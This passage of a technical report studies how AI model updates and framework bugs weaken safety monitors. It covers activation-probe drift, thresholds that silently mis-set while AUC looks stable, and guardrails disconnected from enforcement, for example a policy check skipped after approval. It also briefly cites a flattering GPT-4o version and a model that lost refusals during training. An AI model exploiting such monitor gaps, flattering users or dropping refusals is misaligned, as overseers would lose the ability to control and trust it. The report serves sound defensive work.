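| First | 0.70 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Update 2 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Update 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Update 4 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

A hospital that compared each version only with the previous one would never reach the limit, however many such updates followed. In general, *n* updates that each stay just below a limit of ε can together change a system by almost *n* times ε. Comparing each version with the first reveals the change at update 3, when the assistant sends nearly 50% more patients to book appointments than it did originally.

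The longer comparison also makes better use of a small test set. In the earlier example, a probe lost four percentage points at each of five updates. Each loss was smaller than the typical random variation between two tests of 100 messages, about 6.6 points. The total loss of 20 points is about three times that variation, so it would be good evidence of a decline.

For safety decisions, the baseline should be the last fully assessed version. Only another full assessment should move it forward. If a quick check moves it, the hospital will be back to comparing each version only with the one before it. Anthropic's 2024 policy measured growth in effective computing power from the last model that had received a full assessment, so two successive doublings would have triggered a new assessment even though neither would have done so alone. The FDA's impact assessment instead requires the manufacturer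 to consider the combined effect of all the planned changes before making any of them.

Users need a baseline other than the first version, and the hospital could use the version it last told them about. Under Ferrario and Hatherley's rule, update 4 in the table would trigger another notice because it is still more than 0.10 from the first version, although almost nothing has changed since the notice about update 3. Repeated notices like this would cause the overload that Ferrario and Hatherley want to avoid. Measuring from the last announced version would also detect a return to earlier behaviour. If update 5 restored the original figures exactly, its distance from the first version would be zero and the rule would not trigger a notice, but nurses who had adjusted to update 4 would be unprepared for the change.

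The rule can detect only what the operator measures. In the stroke example, overall accuracy barely moved, so measuring only that would have triggered no notice. The operator would have needed a separate measurement for elderly patients. The operator also has to decide how much each measurement should count. The simple sum treats a three-point rise in appointment advice as equal to a three-point fall in the probe's catch rate, which few hospitals would accept. Ferrario and Hatherley allow operators to weight the measurements, and to weight deterioration more heavily than improvement, but they leave the choice of weights to each operator.

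An old baseline eventually becomes hard to use. A supplier of rented models may withdraw the approved version, so nobody can run it alongside the new one. The acceptance criteria can also go out of date. Bradley recommends testing a routinely retrained model against its original criteria, on the original test data where possible. If the retraining introduces a new group of patients or a new instrument, he advises returning to the risk assessment, because the original criteria may no longer be appropriate.

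### How strict the thresholds should be

People disagree about where to set the threshold for re-assessment. One argument for a low threshold is that suppliers change their models often. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society, a policy organisation, analysed 143 updates by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. It found that 61.1% could have increased large-scale risks by adding features, strengthening capabilities or reaching more users, while only 4.8% were mainly about safety or security. Most of the updates received no comprehensive assessment, although some improved the models considerably. Updated versions scored on average 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning than the versions first released.

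The 61.1% is a count of possibilities rather than of harm. The paper's examples of updates that deserve a comprehensive assessment include launching an app on a new type of phone, which may change who uses a model but not what it can do. Still, an update that looks routine can change a model's behaviour, as it did when OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

The argument against a low threshold is that assessments take time and delay updates, including safety fixes. If 61.1% of the 143 updates had required a comprehensive assessment, there would have been about 87 assessments in 16 months, or roughly one a month for each company. Schnurr adds that a low threshold for a change of purpose could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into legal providers of high-risk systems. Schnurr gives the example of a company whose personnel staff use a general assistant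 to summarise CVs. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes Schnurr's paper, and such companies would benefit from narrower duties, but the difficulty is still real.

Whether to release a fix before a full review depends on how long the review takes, how likely the fix is to contain a defect, and how long a defect would go unnoticed. Suppose that a new way of phrasing requests has halved the invented hospital's catch rate, so that the probe misses an extra 3.5 harmful messages a week, and that the data team has a fix ready. If the hospital waits three weeks for a full review, the probe misses about 10 more messages than it would with the fix. If the hospital releases the fix at once, the fix might contain a defect that makes the probe miss another 3.5 messages a week. With only a yearly test, such a defect would go unnoticed for about 26 weeks on average, and the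 probe would miss about 91 messages. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of a defect is above roughly 12%.

If the hospital re-tests the probe a week after releasing the fix, a defect causes only 3.5 missed messages. Immediate release is then better by this count, however likely a defect is, but the count doesn't reflect how serious each missed message is. The argument for strict approval before release is therefore strongest where testing afterwards is slow, or where a single failure could do irreversible harm.

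One compromise is to vary the scrutiny with the type of update. *Proportional oversight* recommends comprehensive assessments for new capabilities, features and platforms, and simplified assessments or none for minor improvements. It also recommends encouraging safety updates. This would speed up urgent fixes, but it relies on the supplier's description of an update's purpose. A supplier would call a filter update that blocks more harmful drafts a safety update, even if it might also block ordinary questions about painkillers.

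It is unclear under EU law whether a safety fix requires a new assessment. The AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" covers changes that affect compliance, but does not specify whether improvements count. Schnurr looks to the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products and has a very similar definition. Under the Commission's draft guidance on that law, the test is whether an update brings new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. Applied to AI, this test would exempt most genuine safety fixes from a new assessment, but still require one for a fix that creates a new problem.

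Bradley suggests judging a change by how far it moves the system's behaviour from its original acceptance criteria. A small adjustment to a threshold may then need much more further work than a large retraining that hardly alters the results. This is a better measure than the supplier's label, but it requires a test after every change. The hospital could manage this with a scripted test, and keep the legal re-assessment and the slower checks by people for updates that change the test results.

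Vendors' unannounced updates remain a problem wherever the threshold for re-assessment is set. Bradley points out that a laboratory stays responsible for re-validation even when the vendor controls the timing and content of an update. He recommends a contract clause requiring notice of updates, plus periodic document reviews or independent tests to check whether the vendor complies.

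## Experiments on model updates and the safeguards around the model

Most of these rules leave the operator to work out whether an update has weakened a safeguard. Researchers have measured such weakening in experiments, first in the model's own refusals of harmful requests. The most detailed recent experiments are on activation probes.

### The model's own refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can undo some of this. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers found in 2023 that fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards even when the people doing it had no harmful purpose. The invented hospital's adapter was also fine-tuned for a harmless purpose, on the nurses' past replies, which contain nothing dangerous but probably few refusals.

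Developers can cause the same problem themselves. *Probe based data attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, describes a case in OLMo 2 7B, a small open model. During preference training, in which a developer shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one, the model began to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. Goodfire's researchers used a probe to find the training examples responsible. Removing these examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63% without harming the model's general performance. Only someone who has the training data and has already noticed the problem can make this repair.

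Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to rule out such damage before an update happens. They look for a range for each of the model's weights, so that the model still meets a chosen standard, such as a minimum accuracy on its original task, while every weight stays within its range. Their program calculates a limit on how badly the model can perform within these ranges, so nobody has to test each possible update. If later training pushes a weight out of its range, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a weight may lie between 0.35 and 0.48 and training would move it to 0.55, the program sets it to 0.48.

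The guarantee holds whatever data the update uses, but it depends on the sample of examples behind the standard. For an error rate calculated on *N* examples, the worst case must be below the permitted rate by at least

√(ln(1/β) / 2*N*)

where β is the chance of being wrong that the operator will accept. With 1,000 examples and β at 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. With 10,000 examples it is 1.2.

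The method is far from able to protect the refusals of a full chat model. In the tests on language, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only a final layer that classified text, for example as hate speech, and left the underlying language model unchanged. The worst-case calculation becomes more pessimistic as a network gets deeper, so it might allow almost no change to the early layers of a large model. The guarantee also covers only the chosen standard, so a certificate for the accuracy of the hospital's drafts would not cover its probe.

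### Freezing a probe and changing the model

Operators add detectors partly because refusals can fail. Probes are detectors that add almost no computation because they use numbers the model has already calculated, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. But relying on those numbers also ties each probe to one version of the model.

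Duan measured how much that matters in two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have roughly 2 billion and 7 billion weights. For each model, Duan trained probes to act as four different monitors:

- The harmfulness monitor flags harmful requests.
- The privacy monitor flags text that contains personal data.
- The refusal monitor separates requests that a model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them.
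- The high-stakes monitor flags situations where a lot depends on the answer. Duan built its examples from templates, so its results are less realistic than the others.

Duan then froze the probes and updated the models in 12 ways. Five were forms of quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. Three added an adapter fine-tuned on general instructions, safety behaviour or removing personal data. Another three merged the same adapters permanently into the model's weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on top of a quantised model.

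Each monitor had probes at six layers of the model, and Duan trained every probe five times on different subsets of the data. This gives 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed only 2,520 because three kinds of compressed model were not available for Gemma. A loss of at least 0.05 in AUC counted as a big drop, and a probe whose AUC fell below 0.70 counted as unusable.

| Type of update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable afterwards |
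|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all five forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the form | 1.9% | 0% |
| Adapter added | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter trained on a compressed model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Keeping an adapter separate and merging it into the weights damaged almost the same probes by almost exactly the same amount, so the damage came from the change in the weights, not from how the software applied it. Duan recommends re-testing probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantisation.

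The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models, but the percentages are less informative. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight adapters, four for each model, and include layers an operator would not have chosen. The 43% figure therefore describes the combinations Duan tested, not the chance that a particular hospital's probe will fail after fine-tuning.

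The monitors also differed widely. The next table covers all 12 updates together.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

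An update's purpose does not reliably predict which probes it will damage. Training a model to remove personal data did the most harm to the privacy probes, but safety training left the refusal probes comparatively stable.

A small loss of AUC can also accompany a larger loss of recall. The harmfulness probes typically lost 0.024 in AUC but 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. AUC covers every threshold, while an operator normally uses a single strict one. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate depends on one or two of them.

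In most cases the updated model still contained the information that the probe needed. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations in 42 cells typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Fine-tuning had changed how the activations represented the condition, and the old probe was fitted to the earlier representation. Probes that read the model's replies lost more AUC than probes that read the prompts (0.082 compared with 0.030), but this comparison covered only 12 cells.

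### Predicting and repairing the damage

A company with hundreds of probes might not have time to re-test them all after every update. Duan therefore trained a program to predict each probe's loss from facts available beforehand, such as the type of update, the layer, and how far apart the two classes of activations were. Duan compared the program's predictions with a table of average losses in similar cells.

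Duan scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of losses matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. On a family of updates it had never seen, the program scored 0.72 and the table scored 0.58. On a model it had never seen, the program scored 0.67 and the table 0.64, a difference too small to meet the target Duan had set in advance. The study included only two models, so the program had to learn from one and predict for the other.

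When only 30% of the probes could be re-tested, choosing them by the program's ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than using a simpler ordering. Duan regards the ranking as a way to decide what to test first, not as a replacement for testing. The invented hospital has only one probe, so it has nothing to rank and should re-test that probe.

Duan also tested a repair that needs no labelled examples:

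1. Run the same prompts through the old model and the new one, and record both sets of activations.
2. Calculate a matrix that converts the new activations into close approximations of the old ones.
3. Apply this matrix to the new model's activations before they reach the old probe.

Duan calls this realignment, and tried it in a separate set of 216 cells. The probe needed no repair in 105 of these, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. The standard for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70, but the results were much better. The harmfulness probes, for example, returned to an AUC of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates. When Duan matched activations to the wrong prompts as a control, the probes got much worse, so the calculation alone does not explain the improvement.

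### The same ranking with the wrong threshold

Duan's recall figures show how many harmful prompts a probe would catch if someone reset its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts again. In a live system, nobody resets the threshold unless they know it is wrong. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what happens when nobody resets the threshold.

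For each model, the researchers trained a probe to detect harmful prompts, chose the layer where it worked best, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later public version. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 tests. In the first phase, every update started from a base model, which has no chat training, and most led to the chat version of the same model. The second phase covered newer releases of chat models and successive stages of chat training.

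The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells and fell by more than half in one. In the other seven it moved less. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so Duan's criteria would not have identified a problem in any of the 18. These are five of the results:

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
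| OLMo 2 7B, base model to first stage of chat training | 5.9 times as high | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base models | 3.2 times as high | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of chat training | Almost unchanged | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | About one-eighteenth as high | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

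In all ten cells where false alarms at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, but the extra false alarms are a serious drawback. The invented hospital receives 10,000 messages a week, so a rise like the one in the first row would increase its false alarms from about 100 a week to about 1,500. The assistant would withhold all those drafts, and the nurses might stop taking its flags seriously.

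The update in the last row is more dangerous because the probe missed far more harmful prompts. If the hospital's probe changed in the same proportion, it would catch three or four harmful messages a week instead of seven, and its false alarms would fall from about 100 to about 6. Total flags would drop from 107 to about 9, which anyone looking at the dashboard would notice. A sudden fall in flags after an update may therefore signal trouble, but a steady count, as in the earlier dashboard example, does not show that the probe still works.

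### Why the AUC misses the change

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless messages follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With the threshold at *T*, the share of harmless messages that it flags is

1 − Φ((*T* − μ)/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If μ is 0 and σ is 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless messages. Now suppose an update raises every score by 1.3. The threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, so the probe flags about 15%. Harmful messages also score 1.3 higher, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

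The same reasoning gives the catch rate. If the harmful scores are also normally distributed with the same spread, the AUC depends only on *d*, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, sets out the formula:

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

The Mistral probe's original AUC of 0.917 corresponds to a distance of 1.96. At that distance, the probe should catch 1 − Φ(2.33 − 1.96), or about 36%, of harmful prompts before the update and 1 − Φ(1.03 − 1.96), or about 82%, afterwards. Shire and Kim measured 39.6% and 79.1%, so a simple shift in the scores accounts for most of the change.

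Updates can also change the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation of the harmless scores grew from 1 to 1.5 while the mean stayed at 0, the share flagged would rise from 1% to about 6%. Shire and Kim checked how well the changes in mean and spread together explained their second-phase results, using 63 cells from several layers. Using the new mean and standard deviation, they calculated the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 cells, compared with 46 using the mean alone. In the 22 cells where the rate had moved, which matter most, the figures were 17 and 9, so the explanation is good but incomplete.

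The strictness of the threshold also matters. If the hospital's probe flagged 5% of harmless messages, the same shift of 1.3 would raise this to about 37%. The increase would be sevenfold instead of fifteenfold, but it would add many more false alarms. In Shire and Kim's tests, the rate at least doubled in five of the 18 cells with a 5% target, compared with ten at 1%. They do not conclude that looser thresholds are safer, because damage was more common at 5% in another of their tests, which allowed for chance variation in setting the threshold.

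### Which updates move the threshold

The result of ten cells out of 18 doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Eight of the ten come from the first phase, where Shire and Kim gave chat models prompts without the usual chat formatting. Few operators would set up a probe on a base model and then switch to a chat model in this way.

A hospital is more likely to replace one released chat model with the next. Only four of the updates were of this kind. Of these, one at least doubled the false-positive rate and one at least halved it. The rate rose to 2.3 times its previous level in the update from the Llama 3 chat model to Llama 3.1, but the model's standard system text also changed, so the weights may not be the only cause.

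Whether an update makes a probe too strict or too lenient can also depend on the probe's design. Shire and Kim normally averaged the activations over the user's whole message. When they used only the last position in the prompt and reselected the layer, the same Llama update made the probe too lenient instead of too strict. An operator therefore cannot predict the effect from someone else's test of the same update.

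An update can be unsafe even when the version number changes little or the model is trained only briefly. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 more than tripled the false-positive rate of the base model's probe, even though a standard measure of similarity between the two models' activations stayed at or above 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25, 100 and 400 steps, and the threshold was furthest from its target after 25 steps.

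The type of training data mattered more. Fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, moved the false-positive rate five to six times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They ran each kind of training only once, so the result needs repeating, but it is a reason to test updates even when the supplier describes them as safety improvements.

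When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral model on a different type of graphics processor, the activations changed slightly but the false-positive rate stayed within 0.3% of its previous value. Bradley's advice to review a system when its hardware changes may still be sensible, but these results suggest that new hardware is a lower priority for review than a new model. The test covered only one model and two processors.

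An overall false-positive rate can also hide a problem with particular messages. XSTest, a public test set, includes safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged these safe questions about 2.2 times as often, while its false-positive rate on ordinary test prompts rose by only 17%. The hospital's equivalent would be a parent asking how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. The hospital should include such questions among its harmless test messages and count them separately.

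The evidence is also limited because all these papers are preprints. Shire and Kim tested only open models with up to 9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models, and they make no claims about how any deployed system behaves. But they note that Google researchers' work on probes informed the safeguards in public versions of Gemini, so the question matters for large commercial systems too. They also describe an anonymous paper, still under review, that tracked a threshold with a 5% target through the training stages of two other small models. There too, the rankings held while the threshold drifted.

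### Two standards for a successful repair

Duan recommends realignment as the default repair because it restored the AUC in every cell that needed it, and no cell needed a separate adjustment to the scores. Shire and Kim reach a different conclusion. They applied realignment to their own probes and checked the false-positive rate at the old threshold, counting it as wrong if it differed from the target by more than a factor of 1.5.

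They tried two ways of calculating the matrix. Ridge regression, which can stretch and compress the activations, left the rate wrong in all 27 of their tests. The Procrustes method, which can only rotate or reflect them, left it wrong in 13. The AUC remained acceptable in every test.

A repair can succeed as measured by AUC and still fail at the old threshold, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose realignment returns the mean of the hospital's harmless scores to its old value but narrows their spread by 20%. The order could stay the same, but the old threshold would now flag about 0.18% of harmless messages instead of 1%, and the probe would probably miss more harmful ones.

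The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Shire and Kim did not test realignment on the kind of damage that Duan repaired, because none of their probes had lost enough AUC to need repair by Duan's standard. They also had to choose how to calculate the matrix, because Duan's paper does not specify it. The safest reading is that realignment can restore a probe's ability to tell harmful messages from harmless ones, but an operator also needs the right threshold, so someone must still check it afterwards.

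The same caution applies to Duan's reassuring result for quantisation. The typical AUC loss was between 0.002 and 0.006, similar to the loss in the Mistral test, where the false-positive rate rose fifteenfold. Duan did not measure false-positive rates at a fixed threshold, and Shire and Kim did not test quantisation. If the hospital's hosting contractor quantises the model to save money, the probe's ranking will probably remain accurate, but these experiments do not show whether its threshold will still work.

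### Reusing a probe on a larger model or with different messages

Tsatsos offers further evidence that rankings survive, including in larger models. He trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a distilled model. Developers make a distilled model by training the base model on a stronger model's written reasoning.

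The probes were trained on XSTest, whose unsafe questions use the same alarming words as its safe ones. When the model changed, the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on new kinds of XSTest question, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from OR-Bench, a separate collection not used in training.

The models' internal representations had nevertheless moved. Tsatsos calculated the direction in each model's activations from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. In the successors, this direction had rotated by 17° to 35°. If rotation were the only cause of loss, the share of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts that a probe keeps would equal the cosine of the angle, which is 87% for 30°. On the distilled models, the old probes kept between 88% and 98% of what a newly trained probe could achieve. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC, so measuring how far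 a model's activations have moved cannot replace testing the probe.

Thresholds were much less reliable. When Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, that threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Only the prompts changed in this test, so it is evidence about moving a threshold to a new population of prompts, not about model updates.

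Tsatsos tested the base models' probes on both the base models and their distilled successors, using the default threshold without adjusting it for any data. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the successors.

A detector that uses only the text would avoid some of this trouble, but Tsatsos found that simple text classifiers were less accurate than the probes. On XSTest, the best text classifier had an AUC of 0.728, while the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. These classifiers used only words or short strings of letters, so a commercial text filter might do better.

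### Re-setting the threshold

Shire and Kim recommend checking the probe's threshold after each update. The operator keeps a set of messages that people have confirmed to be harmless, runs them through the new model, and measures what share the probe flags at the old threshold. If that share differs from the target, the operator picks a new threshold from the new scores. With 1,000 messages and a 1% target, the new threshold goes at the tenth-highest score. The probe stays the same, and nobody has to label new messages.

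In the nine first-phase cells, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Counting flags on the stored messages was also much better than the AUC at detecting changes in that rate. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, counting identified 94% of those where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on Duan's criteria identified 2%. Counting also raised false alarms in about 11% of the combinations without such a change. Some such errors are unavoidable when only about ten flags are expected in 1,000 messages, so a larger set is better.

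The stored messages must resemble the ones the system receives. A threshold chosen with public test prompts may be wrong for patients' questions, as Tsatsos's comparison of XSTest with OR-Bench suggests. The stored messages must also all be harmless. If the hospital's 1,000 messages included ten harmful ones with very high scores, those ten would take up the whole 1% allowance, and the new threshold would be higher than every harmless message's score.

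An operator could avoid having people check messages by setting the new threshold to flag the same share of recent live messages as the old one did, such as the top 1%. Shire and Kim found that this works if the proportion of harmful messages stays constant. When the proportion rose from 1% to 5% between the old and new samples, the false-positive rate on their main set of prompts fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts. The method would therefore make the probe more lenient when harmful messages became more common.

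Re-setting the threshold restores the false-positive rate, but not necessarily the catch rate. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the re-set threshold, compared with 40% originally. The hospital therefore also needs to test the probe on its labelled harmful messages to see whether it still catches enough of them.

The two counts together help to show which repair is needed. In the 2029 adapter example, the probe's catch rate fell from 70% to 52%, and the hospital retrained the probe. The hospital could first have counted the probe's flags on its 1,000 harmless messages. If the adapter had lowered all the scores by the same amount, and the scores were normally distributed, the false-positive rate would have fallen from 1% to about 0.26%, or two or three messages. Lowering the threshold would then have restored both rates. If the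 probe still flagged ten harmless messages, a new threshold could have raised the catch rate only by causing more false alarms, and the hospital would have been right to realign or retrain the probe.

After realigning or retraining, the hospital has to set the threshold again, because both change the scores. It should run the final test through the live connecting software to check that the software still acts on the flags.

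## Software changes that disconnect a guardrail from its decision

Even a probe with the right threshold is useless if the connecting software doesn't act on its flags, and an update can cause this without changing the model or the probe. Junchi Liao's October 2026 study, *Monitor-Validity Failures*, examines such failures by studying repairs to public frameworks, the shared code that programmers use to connect models, tools and guardrails. In each case the application kept running with its safety check in place, but the check either never received the evidence it needed or found a problem that nothing acted on.

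### A match that blocked nothing

One case comes from NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for adding guardrails to AI applications. One of its detectors searches text for patterns the operator has banned, such as anything in the format of a credit card number. In the faulty version, the detector correctly reported a match, but the library released the text anyway because it lacked a mapping, a short piece of code that turns "match found" into "block". After the developers added the mapping, the library blocked the same text.

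The library's default rules probably explain why the missing code led to a release instead of an error. According to NVIDIA's reference page *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*, when a detector had no mapping of its own, the library read "true" as allowed and "false" as blocked, blocked numbers below 0.5, and allowed everything else. NVIDIA's page on the pattern detector shows that its result is a record with several fields, so the last rule would have let every match through. The library would also have released harmful text and blocked the rest if an unmapped detector used "true" to mean "problem found".

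NVIDIA later removed these defaults. Its *Rail Outcomes* describes the replacement, in which the library's safety checks must return an explicit decision to allow, block or rewrite the text. Code that still supplies an old mapping now causes an error, which a programmer will notice. The operator must also update the rule that reads the decision, because updating only the detector could disconnect the two again. The library also doesn't apply rewrites to streamed text, which appears piece by piece as the model writes it. A hospital that relies on a filter to remove names from drafts could lose that protection by turning on streaming.

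NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the same version, 0.24.0, list fixes for two similar faults. When an operator requested checks that could not run on the messages supplied, the library could return a pass. The library also counted a safety model's answer as a successful check when it could not parse that answer. A safer default is to block whenever the result is unclear, although this causes more interruptions. The invented hospital could easily tolerate them, since a nurse can write the reply without a draft.

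### Testing with a harmless marker

A bug report that mentions a guardrail does not prove that the guardrail failed. Liao therefore tested each suspected failure with a marker, a harmless piece of text that the guardrail should catch, such as a made-up password or the name of a banned tool. The test, which Liao calls a canary contract, works like this:

1. Take the version of the framework just before the repair and the version just after it.
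2. Put the marker only in the part of the data that the repair concerns.
3. Run both versions and check whether the monitor saw the marker.
4. Where the monitor should trigger an action, such as a block, check separately whether the action followed.

The marker must be in only one place because a copy elsewhere might trigger the guardrail through a path that still works. The separate checks show where the fault is. In the NeMo case, the detector received the marker, so a test that checked only that step would have passed the faulty version. Liao compared the full test with simpler ones on five cases. Ordinary functional tests passed in all five, and checking only what the monitor received was not enough in two.

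A case counted only if it met six conditions:

- Liao could identify the versions before and after the repair.
- There was evidence that the developers meant the guardrail to cover this path or an equivalent one.
- The marker gave a repeatable result and was only on the changed path.
- The monitoring code ran in the faulty version.
- The faulty version missed the marker or failed to act on it.
- The repaired version corrected the same failure.

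These conditions exclude crashes, ordinary new features, and faults that made the system block too much. The condition about the developers' intentions leaves the most room for judgement. The main evidence was an existing test in eight of the confirmed cases, developers' discussions in five, the configuration or documentation in four, and how the guardrail treated an equivalent path in one.

### Four ways to lose the connection

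Liao confirmed 18 cases in 11 groups of projects, written in Python, TypeScript, Java and C#. In 14 of them, the failure reached an enforcement point, where the software should have blocked or rewritten something, paused for a person, or applied a limit or rule. In three others, evidence did not reach a checking program or a safety prompt, and in the remaining case it did not reach a monitoring channel. Liao sorted the cases into four families.

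| Family | Cases | What goes wrong | Hospital equivalent (invented example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 5 | The evidence is in a part of the data that the monitor does not read | The patient's record number moves out of the draft, so the filter cannot tell whose name is allowed |
| Adapter | 5 | The detector's result does not lead to an action | The filter starts to return "match" instead of "block", and the connecting software does not recognise the word |
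| Authority | 4 | Two records describe the same event, and the monitor reads the wrong one | The system keeps both the original draft and the nurse's edited reply, and the filter checks the original |
| Surface | 4 | The framework adds a new kind of content, or creates content after the check | The assistant adds a separate sheet of care instructions, but the filter reads only the main text |

In one carrier case, an analyser detected a forbidden tool call nested inside a larger message. The framework had labelled only the outer message "pending", so the analyser discarded the violation as not pending.

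LiteLLM passes requests between applications and models. According to its release note *v1.91.3*, its text guardrails had been "scanning an empty payload" when requests arrived in a newer format. *v1.90.4*, which describes the same fix for an earlier line of releases, lists eight affected guardrails, including products from several suppliers. All eight used the same helper code to extract the text, so an operator who had installed two of them for extra protection would have lost both for those requests.

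### What the 18 cases cannot show

These cases do not show how common such failures are, because Liao chose ones that could be reproduced reliably. Liao confirmed no such failures in a random batch of 55 code changes that developers had accepted, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 5%. A later search of 300 recent proposals, 186 of them accepted, found one more case and left three unresolved. All these figures count repairs, so they leave out faults that nobody has noticed.

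The study also does not show that updates caused the failures. Each test compares a faulty version with a repaired one, and Liao did not establish for any of the 18 cases that an earlier version had worked. Eight cases involve newly supported kinds of content, which the guardrail may never have covered. This makes little practical difference to an operator, because a hospital loses protection when it installs the faulty version or turns on the new feature.

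In one experiment, switching a guardrail from observing to enforcing let a forbidden edit bypass it. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, studied software that lets a model act, for example by editing files. One system had a policy check that forbade certain edits and an approval step that asked a person. It ran the two in order and stopped once either gave a final answer. The researchers put the policy check first and confirmed that it received an edit. Switching the check to enforcing then moved it behind the approval step, so when the operator approved a forbidden edit, the system carried it out without running the policy check. Turning the approval step off and on again restored the check.

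Both parts were active throughout, and nobody changed any code. In a second system, saving a permission for later use had a similar effect, because the policy check applied only to requests that still needed approval. Xia and colleagues arranged these sequences, so the results don't show how often operators run into them. But the first system could go wrong without an unusual sequence. In all 24 starts for which the researchers recorded the order, the approval step came first, although the configuration file listed the policy check first. A record of version numbers would show none of this, so a change of settings or a restart should also trigger a test.

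### Why ordinary tests miss these faults

Software tests usually check that a system does its job, so they can miss a disconnected guardrail that leaves the system otherwise working. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) measured how much such tests miss. The study made 1,084 altered copies of ten workflows in which several AI agents share a task, each copy with one deliberate fault. In 177 copies, the fault could lead an agent to use a tool that the original workflow forbade. Three sets of tests, designed to imitate common practice, caught between 40% and 56% of these 177 faults.

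The first three test sets did worse when the fault deleted a restriction, catching between 19% and 28% of the detectable cases. In one customer-service workflow, for example, the agent that answers general questions must not change seat bookings. A normal test asks this agent a question, and it answers well whether or not the restriction is still there. A fourth set, which also tried every forbidden action, caught every detectable case, but only because the researchers defined detectable cases as those this set could reveal. All ten workflows used OpenAI's agent toolkit and a single model, and the faults were artificial. The experiment therefore supports testing forbidden actions directly, but it gives no failure rate for real systems.

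Bugs in the frameworks are also often silent. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) classifies 5,669 bug reports from five agent frameworks, and 76% of them concern software that did the wrong thing. Many of the causes involve configuration and how programs exchange and read data. The reports cover all kinds of functions, so they don't show how many of the bugs affected a guardrail.

### Connecting software in the inventory

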